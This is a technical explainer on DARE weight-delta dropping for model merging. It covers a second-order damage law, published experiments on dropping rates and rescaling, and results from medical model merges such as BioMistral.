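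A bound on absolute shifts also cannot show whether a shift matters. Doubling every delta entry doubles both the noise and the effect of the training, so predicting failure requires the ratio of the two.

### Why a first-order analysis misses the failures

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, used the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, to study the question. They followed a straight path from the domain model's weights to the weights after DARE, multiplying the slope of the loss at each point by the distance moved.

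Each surviving entry overshoots its original value by a fraction p/(1 − p), and a share 1 − p of the entries survive. Each dropped entry falls short by its whole value, and a share p of them are dropped. If the mask is unrelated to the slope, the overall effect is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-p) - p = 0$$

The predicted change in the loss is zero.

When they shrank or enlarged entries according to each entry's sign, instead of choosing entries at random, accuracy on GSM8K stayed near 75%. When they sorted entries by the sign of the product of the entry and the slope of the loss, accuracy was at or near zero in five of six settings. A mask therefore does not have to be random, but it must not systematically favour entries that raise the loss or entries that lower it.

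The calculation predicts zero change at every drop rate p, so it cannot be used to find the rate at which dropping fails. It assumes that the mask and the slope are unrelated, which is reasonable at the start of the path. Further along, the slope depends on the mask, because the mask set the path's direction. Correcting for this adds a term proportional to p/(1 − p) for the curvature of the loss.

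### A law for the damage

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calculated the curvature term for a model's predictions. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. For a small weight change, the divergence between the domain model and its base is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}F_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

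F is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. Fᵢᵢ measures how strongly changing weight i alone alters the predictions, and Fᵢⱼ measures whether changes to weights i and j reinforce or cancel each other. The matrix is far too large to write down, but computing the whole expression requires only the rate at which the model's outputs change as its weights move along the delta. Shiromani computed that rate exactly, using about as much compute as three ordinary runs of the model over the same text.

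Random dropping affects the two sums differently. Entries i and j both survive with probability (1 − p)², and rescaling multiplies their product by 1/(1 − p)², so on average the sum over pairs is unchanged. A single squared entry survives with probability 1 − p and is multiplied by the same 1/(1 − p)², so on average it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The excess is the noise. The divergence between the model after DARE and the domain model is therefore about

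$$\tfrac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2$$

To measure the remaining sum, Shiromani kept every delta entry at its size and position but gave it a random sign. Random signs make the terms for pairs cancel on average, which leaves the sum over single entries. The ratio of the real delta's effect to the sign-flipped delta's effect is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^{\top}F\Delta}{\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2}$$

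A ρ of 100 means that the real change alters the predictions 100 times as much as changes of the same sizes with scrambled signs. A ρ of 1 means that the entries work together no better than chance. Dividing the divergence that DARE causes by the divergence that training caused gives the relative damage:

$$\text{relative damage} \approx \frac{p}{(1-p)\,\rho}$$

Shiromani uses p for the share kept, so the formula appears in the paper as (1 − p)/(pρ). A relative damage of 0.02 means that dropping changed the predictions 2% as much as the original training did.

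The ratio ρ plays the same role for a whole model as the signs did for one output in the table of 4,096 inputs. It is high when many small changes push the predictions the same way. A random sample of those changes, scaled up, then pushes the predictions in nearly the same direction as the full set.

### The test on six released deltas

Shiromani applied DARE to six published deltas at drop rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 and measured the damage on 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, mathematics and code. Four deltas came from post-training Qwen models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights. The other two came from successive training stages of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The other used reinforcement learning that rewards answers an automatic checker marks as correct.

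For the reinforcement-learning delta (ρ = 474), the law predicted damage of 0.2%, 1.9% and 21% at the three drop rates, and the measured damage was 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (ρ = 18.4), it predicted 5.4% at p = 0.5 and 49% at p = 0.9, and the measured damage was 4.8% and 53%. Wherever the predicted damage was below about 50%, the measured damage was within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction.

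Some of the errors can be traced to the law's assumption that F is the same at the base and at the fine-tuned model. For the DPO delta, the measured damage was 1.75 times the prediction at every drop rate, and the average curvature was 1.68 times as high at the fine-tuned model as at the starting point. The largest error in this range came from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose delta is 12% as large as the weights it changed. The damage to that model was already 2.1 times the prediction at p = 0.5.

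The law stops matching the measurements once the predicted damage passes about 1, because the second-order formula holds only for small changes. For the two largest deltas at p = 0.99, the damage was smaller than predicted, but DARE had already destroyed the effect of the training. In this region, the law is useful for marking where usable merges end.

The evidence is limited because each measurement averages only two masks, which differed by 1% to 21%, and no model tested had more than 1.5 billion weights.

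### What the law gives for different kinds of training

Shiromani also measured ρ for the training stages of larger open models. The table applies the law to some of those values. "Weight change" is the length of the delta as a share of the length of the starting weights. "Failed" means the predicted damage is above 1. The last column gives the drop rate at which predicted damage reaches 10%, which is 0.1ρ/(1 + 0.1ρ).

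| Delta | Weight change | ρ | Damage at p = 0.5 | Damage at p = 0.9 | Damage at p = 0.99 | p for 10% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO), OLMo-2-1B | 0.09% | 1,012 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo-2-1B | 0.05% | 474 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 21% | 0.98 |
| All instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | 18.4 | 5% | 49% | failed | 0.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B | 15–16% | 3.2 | 31% | failed | failed | 0.24 |
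| Long stretch of pretraining, Olmo-3-7B | 37–38% | 0.87 | failed | failed | failed | 0.08 |

Shiromani ran DARE on the models in the top three rows. The figures for Olmo-3-7B are calculated only from its measured ρ and the law. But in the test of six deltas, those with ρ of about 6 or less also failed by p = 0.9.

A drop rate that is harmless for one delta can therefore badly damage another. Anyone who takes p = 0.9 from a recipe for a model trained by reinforcement learning and applies it to a model made by heavy supervised fine-tuning should expect to lose most of what the fine-tuning achieved.

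The size of the supervised delta matters too. Shiromani tracked a related ratio, leverage, which compares a delta with a random change of the same overall size. In supervised runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage fell steadily as training moved the weights further, in one run from 59 to 8 within 600 steps. Since most of a post-training delta's leverage comes from coordination between its entries, a lightly fine-tuned domain model probably tolerates more dropping than a heavily fine-tuned one.

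Leverage, by contrast, seems to rise with model size. For supervised runs that had moved the weights equally far, it was four to six times as high in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as in the 0.5-billion-weight version. That fits Yu and colleagues' observation that larger models tolerate higher drop rates, though Shiromani did not test the connection.

The instruction-tuning row is relevant to merges with two deltas, where DARE usually drops entries from both the instruct delta and the domain delta. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, dropping 90% of the instruct delta caused damage about half as large as the effect of instruction tuning.

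### Domain models with heavy continued pretraining

Many medical and legal models go through long continued pretraining, so their deltas may resemble the one in the last row of the table. If so, dropping even half of such a delta would cancel the gain from training. This is an inference, because Shiromani measured no delta produced by continued pretraining on one field's text.

The argument for it rests on why ρ is so low in pretraining (0.82 and 0.92 for the two stretches in the table). Late in a long run, a model's weights mostly jitter around a settled position, because each small batch of text pushes them in a slightly different direction. The difference between two distant checkpoints is then largely accumulated jitter, and in Shiromani's mathematical model, such a change has no more effect than a random one of the same size.

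Continued pretraining may not behave this way, because text from a new field can pull the weights consistently in one direction. Short stretches of ordinary pretraining already show more coordination. In Olmo-3-7B, ρ was 616 over 814 steps, 12 over about 10,800 steps, and between 0.8 and 4.2 over stretches of 100,000 steps or more. In the smaller Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 14 over 1,000 steps to 1.6 over 16,000. The figure of 616 is uncertain, because a few positions in the test text, mostly mathematical, account for much of it, and an earlier, coarser measurement gave about 8. Still, a short run on a narrow field could leave a delta that tolerates a lot of dropping, while a long one probably could not.

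Dropping part of a large delta has done more damage than the law predicts. WizardCoder-Python-13B derives from Llama 2 through Code Llama, which was pretrained further on 500 billion tokens of code. When Yu and colleagues took Llama 2 as the base and dropped only 10% of the delta, the model's scores on two programming tests fell to zero. With ρ = 0.87, the law predicts a relative damage of 13% at that drop rate.

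The gap likely has two causes. Such a delta is probably too large for a second-order formula to be accurate. The damage is also measured relative to the total change in predictions, and 13% of a very large change can be more than the entire effect of a light fine-tuning.

WizardCoder's delta entries are often above 0.01 when measured against Llama 2, but usually within 0.0002 of zero when measured against Code Llama, where DARE works well. However, merging into Code Llama can undo only the fine-tuning that came after it, so it cannot restore any general ability lost during Code Llama's continued pretraining.

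### The merge weight shrinks signal and noise alike

Shiromani applied every delta at full strength, but builders usually set the merge weight λ below 1. Lowering λ scales the intended change and the noise equally. The divergence depends on the square of the weight change, so the effect of the domain training and the damage from dropping are both multiplied by λ². The relative damage is still p/((1 − p)ρ), measured against an interpolation with the same λ.

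For the supervised delta with ρ = 3.2, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the noise is still 31% of the interpolation's effect, but only about 8% of the full effect of the domain training, because λ² is a quarter. A low λ can thus make heavy dropping seem harmless, because the merged model stays close to the base and works. But the domain knowledge it takes over is as noisy, relative to its size, as it would be at full strength.

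A lower λ helps with large deltas because it brings the merged weights closer to the base, where the second-order formula is more accurate and sudden collapse is less likely. A delta that fails at λ = 1 may be usable at λ = 0.3.

The same expansion also gives the distance from the base. Averaged over masks, the divergence between a one-delta DARE merge and its base is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\left(1+\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\rho}\right)$$

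The term in brackets is 1 when nothing is dropped and greater than 1 otherwise, so dropping moves the merged model's predictions further from the base as well as away from the interpolation. With ρ = 3.2 and p = 0.5, the divergence from the base is 31% larger than with interpolation at the same λ. In this theory, dropping cannot improve a merge with a single delta. At best, when ρ is high, it does little harm. Dropping might help with two deltas by reducing interference, but the law does not cover this because it describes one delta at a time.

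### Predictions, scores and forgotten abilities

The KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions change, whether for better or worse. It also averages over many positions in a text, and the changes are uneven. For the larger models that Shiromani measured, the most affected tenth of positions accounted for between 43% and 77% of the total divergence. A single wrong token can spoil a solution to a mathematics problem, so two merges with the same divergence can have quite different test scores.

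The law also measures damage relative to the domain model, so zero damage means a perfect copy of that model, including whatever it lost in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the domain model answer too briefly, the merged model would do the same at λ = 1, even with zero damage. Restoring the longer replies requires a lower λ or a second delta that contains the lost behaviour, and the formula does not predict how much of that behaviour either would restore.

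## Experiments that drop part of one model's weight change

In most experiments on dropping, researchers take a fine-tuned model, compute its delta against the pretrained model it came from, apply DARE at a merge weight of 1, and repeat a test of the skill that the fine-tuning taught. If the score stays about the same, a random sample of the delta is enough to preserve that skill.

The design cannot detect recovery from forgetting, because the researchers kept λ at 1 and scored the trained skill, not the abilities that had declined. A good result therefore shows only that DARE does little harm to a domain model. A bad result shows model builders which kind of delta they should not thin.

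### The original tests on models from 2023

Yu and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Code Llama with 7 to 70 billion weights. These were leading open models in 2023 and are now several generations old. The drop rates ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.99. The team tested each model on its own specialism: the mathematics model WizardMath on GSM8K and the harder MATH, WizardCoder on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, and WizardLM on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to everyday requests over those of a reference model.

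Dropping 90% of the delta left most scores nearly unchanged. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still performed well, but the 7B and 13B versions failed.

Deng and colleagues tested some rates between those two. At p = 0.95, three mathematics models with 7 billion weights lost 7 to 21 points on GSM8K, from starting scores of 55 to 66. At p = 0.99, all three scored zero. MetaMath-13B fell from 72.3 to 67.1 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.99. A Qwen2 model with half a billion weights already scored zero at p = 0.95.

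Larger models thus seem to tolerate more dropping, but WizardLM-70B is an exception. Its AlpacaEval score fell sharply at p = 0.9, a rate at which the 70-billion-weight mathematics model and the 34-billion-weight code model still worked. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that open-ended instructions require more general abilities, which depend on more of the delta. This matters for domain models because domain training often damages instruction-following, and in a two-delta merge DARE drops part of the delta that is supposed to restore it.

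### What rescaling and randomness contribute

In one control, Yu and colleagues left out the rescaling, and both test scores and the similarity of the layer outputs fell. Dropping 30% or 40% of the delta was enough to lower the scores noticeably, and the gap between the versions with and without rescaling widened as the drop rate p rose.

Dropping without rescaling acts on average like lowering the merge weight λ, so the falling scores also roughly show how quickly a trained skill fades as the merged model moves towards the pretrained base. Dropping 40% of the weight change corresponds to a λ of about 0.6, plus noise.

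Another control replaced the random choice with a rule that drops the smallest entries first, as the trimming step in TIES does. DARE won in most cases, and by more at higher drop rates. Deng and colleagues found the same on their mathematics models:

| GSM8K score at p = 0.95 | Nothing dropped | DARE | Smallest entries dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 15.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 22.8 |
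| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 12.0 |

The small entries together evidently account for much of the weight change's effect. Random dropping keeps a representative sample of them, while keeping only the largest entries removes them all.

Dropping the smallest entries of the delta works badly even when the remaining entries are rescaled. When Yu and colleagues dropped the smallest 70% of the delta in their 7-billion-weight models and scaled up the rest, the GSM8K score fell from 46.7 to 0.4 and the AlpacaEval score from 43.9 to 10.6. The scores fell because rescaling made the change too large. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% account for about 58% of the delta's total size, so multiplying them by 1/0.3 gives a change almost twice as large as the one that training made.

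The last control dropped entries of the fine-tuned weights instead of the delta. Zeroing 10% of the weights cut WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score from 64.2 to 0.4 and WizardLM-13B's AlpacaEval score from 67.2 to 8.6. The tolerance for dropping is therefore specific to the delta, where zeroing an entry restores the pretrained weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already has. This interpretation fits short fine-tuning runs better than continued pretraining, which is meant to add knowledge.

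### Two specialised models that random dropping ruined

Most of these tests used models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Many medical and legal models have also gone through continued pretraining on text from their field. Two experiments come close to that case, and DARE failed in both at low drop rates.

When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of WizardCoder-Python-13B's delta against Llama 2, its HumanEval score fell from 63.41 to 0 and its MBPP score from 55.4 to 0. That delta includes the weight changes from Code Llama's pretraining on code as well as from fine-tuning, just as a medical model's delta against its general ancestor includes the changes from medical pretraining.

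The delta against Code Llama contains only the fine-tuning and is far smaller. Against Llama 2, about 60% of the entries are larger than 0.015 in absolute value, and 20% are larger than 0.038. Against Code Llama, only 20% exceed 0.00018. The same model's delta is thus roughly 200 times as large when Llama 2 is the base.

Yu and colleagues did not report a plain interpolation between WizardCoder and Llama 2. It might also have done badly, since He and colleagues found that Code Llama merged poorly with Llama-2-Chat. The experiment shows that this weight change stops working when part of it is dropped, but leaves open whether the two models can be merged at all.

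The other case is MetaMath-Llemma-7B, which was trained on question-and-answer pairs and Proof-Pile-2, the large mathematical collection. The average entry of its delta against Llama-2-7B is more than 20 times as large as in the three mathematics models in the table above. Deng and colleagues used four methods to drop part of the delta. One of them, WANDA, ranks each entry by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it acts on, so a small change to a weight with large inputs can rank above a large change to a weight with small inputs.

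| GSM8K score (64.5 with nothing dropped) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random drop, no rescaling | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest entries dropped | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| Lowest WANDA ranks dropped | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |

All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that small, a gap of a point or two could be due to chance, but the gap between the random and ranked methods is far larger.

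With a delta this large, dropping the smallest entries works better than DARE, the reverse of the result for small deltas. At low drop rates, ranking by size removes very little and leaves the surviving entries unchanged. If the entries follow a bell curve, the smallest 30% account for only about 7% of the total size. DARE at p = 0.3 drops a random 30% of the entries, large ones included, and enlarges the rest by 43%. The resulting errors are harmless when the delta is small, but here they stop the model from solving any problems.

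TIES-style trimming is therefore safer than DARE at the same density for a heavily pretrained domain model. But no thinning method beat keeping all of this delta, and a merge with only one delta has no interference between deltas to justify the loss.

### How far the 0.002 rule reaches

Based on their successes and the WizardCoder failure, Yu and colleagues concluded that, as a rule of thumb, DARE works when the entries of the delta are small, for instance within 0.002 of zero, and may fail otherwise.

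To apply the rule, a builder subtracts one set of weights from the other and looks at the spread of the differences. This takes minutes and needs no test questions. The rule would have predicted both failures above.

The 0.002 boundary is loose, however, because the average entries in the mathematics models that Deng and colleagues measured are either below 0.001 or, for MetaMath-Llemma, 0.017. The rule also doesn't specify a drop rate. The three mathematics models with small deltas are all well below 0.002, but they all scored zero at p = 0.99.

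Even small deltas of similar size can respond differently to DARE. Abel-7B and MetaMath-7B share a pretrained base and have almost identical average entries, 0.00073 and 0.00072, but at p = 0.95 Abel-7B lost 21 points and MetaMath-7B lost 7. Shiromani's law would attribute this difference to how well the entries of each delta work together, which can't be determined from their size. The 0.002 rule is therefore best used to rule out DARE for deltas well above the threshold, while deltas below it still need a test.

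### Choosing a smaller rescaling factor

Deng and colleagues proposed two remedies, together called DAREx. The simpler one, DAREx-q, changes only the rescaling. It divides the surviving entries by a number q that is larger than DARE's 1 − p, so they grow less.

The benefit follows from the variance calculation for a single output. Write S for the sum of the delta's contributions to that output, and V for the sum of their squares. Dividing by q shrinks the average contribution to S(1 − p)/q, which introduces a systematic error, but it also shrinks the noise. The expected squared error is

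$$S^2\left(1-\frac{1-p}{q}\right)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{q^2}\,V$$

and it is smallest at

$$q=(1-p)+p\,\frac{V}{S^2}$$

When most contributions have the same sign, V is much smaller than S², and the standard factor is nearly optimal. When they partly cancel, q should be larger. In the earlier example of 4,096 equal contributions, 60% of them positive, the best q at p = 0.99 is about 0.016. The surviving entries are then multiplied by 62 instead of 100, and the typical error falls from 78% of the intended change to 61%.

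Deng and colleagues choose q by trying a range of values. With labelled validation questions, they keep the value with the best score. Without labels, they run one batch of text through the original and the thinned model and keep the value that changes the last layer's outputs least. They can also set a separate q for each layer, which helped small text-classification models but made little difference to text-generating ones.

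The table gives GSM8K scores with a single q chosen on validation questions.

| Model | Nothing dropped | DARE, p = 0.95 | DAREx-q, p = 0.95 | DARE, p = 0.99 | DAREx-q, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 19.2 |

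Tuning the factor produced large gains where DARE had collapsed and modest gains elsewhere. On MetaMath-13B at p = 0.9, it raised the score only from 67.1 to 68.8. Even with tuning, every model in the table lost at least a third of its score at p = 0.99.

DAREx-q is also less of a new method than it looks. Dividing by q gives exactly the same weights as ordinary DARE with a merge weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{1-p}{q}$$

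In tests on BERT, a small text-classification model from 2018, the best q at p = 0.99 was about 0.018 on one task and 0.033 on another, equivalent to merge weights (λ) of 0.56 and 0.30. The method recovers the score by moving the model part of the way back to the pretrained one, where the noise does less damage. Tuning λ for a DARE merge does the same thing, and setting λ separately for each layer reproduces the per-layer version.

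Deng and colleagues did not test interpolation at λ = 0.56 or 0.30 with nothing dropped, which would have the same average weights without the noise. They had no reason to, because they wanted to reduce the storage and bandwidth that fine-tuned models need, which depends on the zeros. Merging a domain model with its base does not need the zeros.

In the BERT tests, results can also vary considerably from one mask to another. Over four runs at p = 0.99 on a paraphrase-recognition task, ordinary DARE averaged 80.0 with a standard deviation of 6.1. With the tuned factor, the average was 83.9 and the standard deviation 0.6.

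### Training the model to have a small delta

The other remedy acts during fine-tuning. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Deng and colleagues replaced it with AdamR, which pulls every weight towards its pretrained value instead. The extra term in each update is proportional to

$$\theta-\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

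which is the current delta. The further a weight has moved, the harder AdamR pulls it back, so the finished delta has few large entries and DARE adds less noise.

On BERT at p = 0.99, this raised accuracy on SST-2, a two-way test of whether a film review is positive, from 51.0 (no better than guessing) to 88.2. The full fine-tuned model scored 90.3. On CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the score rose from 4.3 to 57.2. Before any dropping, the restraint had little effect on the full models, changing their scores by between −2.8 and +3.0 points across four tasks on BERT and the similar model RoBERTa.

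Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on mathematics. With ordinary training, its GSM8K score fell steeply at p = 0.9, but with a suitable strength of AdamR it held up at p = 0.99. Too strong a pull lowered the full model's score in some tests, so the strength needs tuning too.

A variant of AdamR penalises the absolute size of each weight's change instead of its square. This leaves many changes close to zero and a few large ones, which suits dropping the smallest ones. With the smallest 99% of changes dropped, the variant raised BERT's SST-2 score from 51.2 to 83.1.

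Only someone who controls the training can use AdamR, so it cannot help with a downloaded domain model. Deng and colleagues also did not test it on continued pretraining, where the pull towards the old weights would work against the large changes that training on new text produces. Staying near the pretrained weights might also reduce forgetting, but the experiments measured performance only on the trained task.

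For a finished model with a large delta, Deng and colleagues recommend choosing what to drop by WANDA ranking rather than at random. If the delta is small, they recommend DAREx-q. If retraining is possible, they recommend AdamR followed by DAREx-q.

Many builders use low-rank adaptation for domain training because it takes little compute, but applying DARE directly to the add-on it produces can badly damage the model. The add-on holds far fewer numbers than the full delta, and each one affects many weights. Dropping 90% of the add-on's entries with DARE cut BERT's SST-2 score from 94.3 to 48.1, and the tuned rescaling factor brought it back to 90.3. DARE in its usual form avoids this problem because builders apply it to the full delta, after folding the add-on into the model's weights.

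### Tests on newer models

In their 2024 study of delta editing, Tang and colleagues tested a generalised form of DARE on two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. DARE sets a random share p of the delta to zero and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged. Their version multiplies that share by a number k instead, and rescales the rest for the same purpose. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 75.4 and 76.4 for every k from 0.5 to 1.5.

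This test is milder than dropping the same share of entries outright. By the same variance calculation as before, its noise is DARE's noise multiplied by |1 − k|, so the noise in this test was never more than half as large as DARE's. Negative values of k, which reverse the sign of the chosen entries and make the noise larger than DARE's, also gave scores close to the original in some settings. The Llama 3 instruct delta therefore seems fairly robust to this kind of noise.

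Tang and colleagues also scaled the whole delta up and down without dropping any of it. Scaling it down did better than scaling it up on most of their eight tests. The exception was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. There, scaling the delta above full strength improved the score significantly. Instruction-following will therefore probably be among the first abilities to decline when the merge weight on an instruct delta is lowered.

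DARE did much worse on Qwen3. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used models with 4 and 30 billion weights, each published in an instruct version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that writes out long reasoning first. They took the difference between the two versions as the delta, dropped 99%, 90% or 50% of it, and rescaled the rest. Even at 50%, the models lost nearly all ability to produce language. The same happened when the researchers used the pretrained model as the base.

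This failure affects more than the trained skill. Both parents in each pair write fluently, but the noise destroyed this shared ability, so a failed DARE merge does not revert to its base's behaviour.

The deltas are again large. Lan and colleagues found entries far beyond ±0.002, and the length of the delta was 7.9% of the length of the instruct model's weights for the smaller pair and 3.8% for the larger. The figures were 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs of models that Yu and colleagues had merged successfully. This relative measure is a better guide than a fixed threshold because it accounts for the size of the weights that training changed.

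Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to density, meaning that the changes are spread over the whole network and no small subset could replace the rest. Density alone does not explain the failure. DARE samples entries at random and does not need the delta to be concentrated in a few of them, and it works well on a dense delta whose entries are strongly coordinated. A large delta with weakly coordinated entries would produce the same collapse, and Lan and colleagues did not measure coordination.

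In two-delta merges, builders often drop half of the official instruct delta based on experiments with Llama 2, which would wreck the merge for these Qwen3 models. Smaller and older Qwen models behave differently. Shiromani measured only about 5% damage from dropping half of the instruct delta of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tolerance has to be tested for each model because it can vary between models from the same developer.

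Plain interpolation between the same Qwen3 pairs worked, with no collapse at any merge weight. As Lan and colleagues raised the weight on the thinking version, the merged models generally wrote longer answers and solved more competition mathematics problems. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely changed, and creative writing got worse at some merge weights.

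## Reports from builders who used DARE merges: medicine and astronomy

The dropping tests used full-strength merges, but people who build domain models rarely do. They set λ below 1 or add the delta of an official instruct model. Three teams have described such merges in some detail, for the medical models BioMistral and Aloe Beta and for AstroSage, an astronomy model in two sizes.

A reader needs four scores on the same test to credit a gain to the dropping: those of the domain model, the general model, the DARE merge, and a merge with the same λ but nothing dropped. Only the BioMistral team published something close to all four.

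### BioMistral 7B

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, started from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, an official instruct model from Mistral AI. They continued its pretraining on 3 billion tokens from about 1.47 million research papers, nearly 99% of them in English. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical literature. The team did no instruction tuning afterwards, so any ability BioMistral 7B has to follow instructions comes from Mistral Instruct.

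They then merged the domain model with Mistral Instruct at equal weight, using DARE, TIES and SLERP in turn. The domain model was itself trained from Mistral Instruct, so there is only one delta.

The model card for the DARE version of BioMistral lists the method as `dare_ties`, with density 0.5, weight 0.5 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as the base. The sign vote has no effect with only one delta, so this is plain DARE with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. Because λ equals the density, each weight in the merged model exactly matches either the medical model or Mistral Instruct, with about half coming from each. The recipe does not set a random seed or `normalize`.

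Labrak and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice medical tests. Six are medical subjects from MMLU. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and comes in versions with four and five answer options, and MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, with the abstract of the relevant paper in the prompt. Each prompt began with three solved examples. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer letters.

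| Test (number of questions) | Mistral Instruct | BioMistral 7B | DARE | TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge (265) | 57.0 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Medical genetics (100) | 56.7 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Anatomy (135) | 46.9 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 51.0 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 57.4 |
| College biology (144) | 58.6 | 56.9 | 64.4 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
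| College medicine (173) | 50.1 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| MedQA, four options (1,273) | 42.3 | 44.4 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| MedQA, five options (1,273) | 34.5 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 72.2 | 37.6 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 68.1 |
| MedMCQA (4,183) | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| **Average of all ten** | 51.2 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| **Average without PubMedQA** | 48.9 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 54.0 |

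### One test supplies most of BioMistral's gain

The DARE merge beats the medical model by an average of 4.3 points across the ten tests, or 43.5 points in total. PubMedQA accounts for 32.4 of those points, about three quarters, and college biology for another 7.5, or about eleven questions out of 144. The other eight tests together add 3.6 points, less than half a point each on average.

On PubMedQA, the merge mostly recovered accuracy lost during continued pretraining. Mistral Instruct scored 72.2 before any medical training and 37.6 after continued pretraining, not far above the 33 expected from random guessing. Labrak and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination caused by the uneven mix of yes, no and maybe among the correct answers.

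The medical model could still read an abstract. After a short supervised fine-tuning on PubMedQA's own training questions, it scored 77.5, against 75.7 for Mistral Instruct with the same fine-tuning. The team's experiments with quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, also suggest this. One 4-bit method raised the medical model's PubMedQA score from 37.6 to 61.7 and another lowered it to 22.4, while no other test score changed by more than 3.3 points. Since rounding adds no medical knowledge, a score that it can change by 24 points probably depends on how the model spreads its answers over the three options, which almost any change to the weights may shift.

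On the nine tests other than PubMedQA, the DARE merge still averaged 52.9, above the midpoint of 50.3 between its two parents' averages. It kept all of the average gain from medical training despite moving halfway back to Mistral Instruct. The merge beat both parents on seven of the ten tests.

### BioMistral's other merges

SLERP at equal weight gives nearly the same model as interpolation at λ = 0.5, so it is close to the average DARE merge, without the noise from dropping. It scored 55.4 against DARE's 54.6, doing better on six tests, the same on one and worse on three, so dropping added nothing here.

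The order reversed when the team fine-tuned every model on the tests' training questions by training small low-rank adapters. The MMLU subjects have no training questions, so the team used the adapter trained on MedQA for them.

| Average of ten tests | Mistral Instruct | BioMistral 7B | DARE | TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples, no fine-tuning | 51.2 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
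| After fine-tuning | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 58.8 |

DARE scored 0.8 points lower than SLERP before fine-tuning and 0.6 points higher after it. Labrak and colleagues concluded that no merging method was best throughout. They report spreads from repeating the tests three times, which reached 2.8 points on a single test for the DARE merge. They made only one DARE merge, with one random mask, so the effect of a different mask is unknown.

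DARE performed about as well as SLERP, which is informative because researchers have rarely tried dropping on the delta from continued pretraining in one field. Theory suggests that the delta from long pretraining cannot tolerate a drop rate of 0.5. However, BioMistral's training was short, at roughly 1,400 update steps per pass through the text, and the merge weight of 0.5 also limited the effect of the noise. The result supports dropping half the delta of a lightly trained medical model at a low merge weight, but it is little evidence about heavier training.

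The team also tried an ensemble, which runs both parents on every question and averages the log-probabilities they give to the answer letters. It scored 54.1 without fine-tuning and 58.7 with it, so both DARE and SLERP did slightly better while using half the computation to answer each question.

Outside PubMedQA, the TIES merge scores within 1.5 points of the unmerged medical model, although an equal-weight merge should lie about halfway to Mistral Instruct. This would make sense if the software normalised the merge weights, which with a single delta turns a λ of 0.5 into 1. TIES would then return the medical model minus its smallest weight changes. If that happened, the comparison is unfair to TIES, which ran at twice the merge weight of the other methods. The software probably did not normalise the DARE merge, judging by its PubMedQA scores, which are close to those of Mistral Instruct,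 as a true halfway merge's would be.

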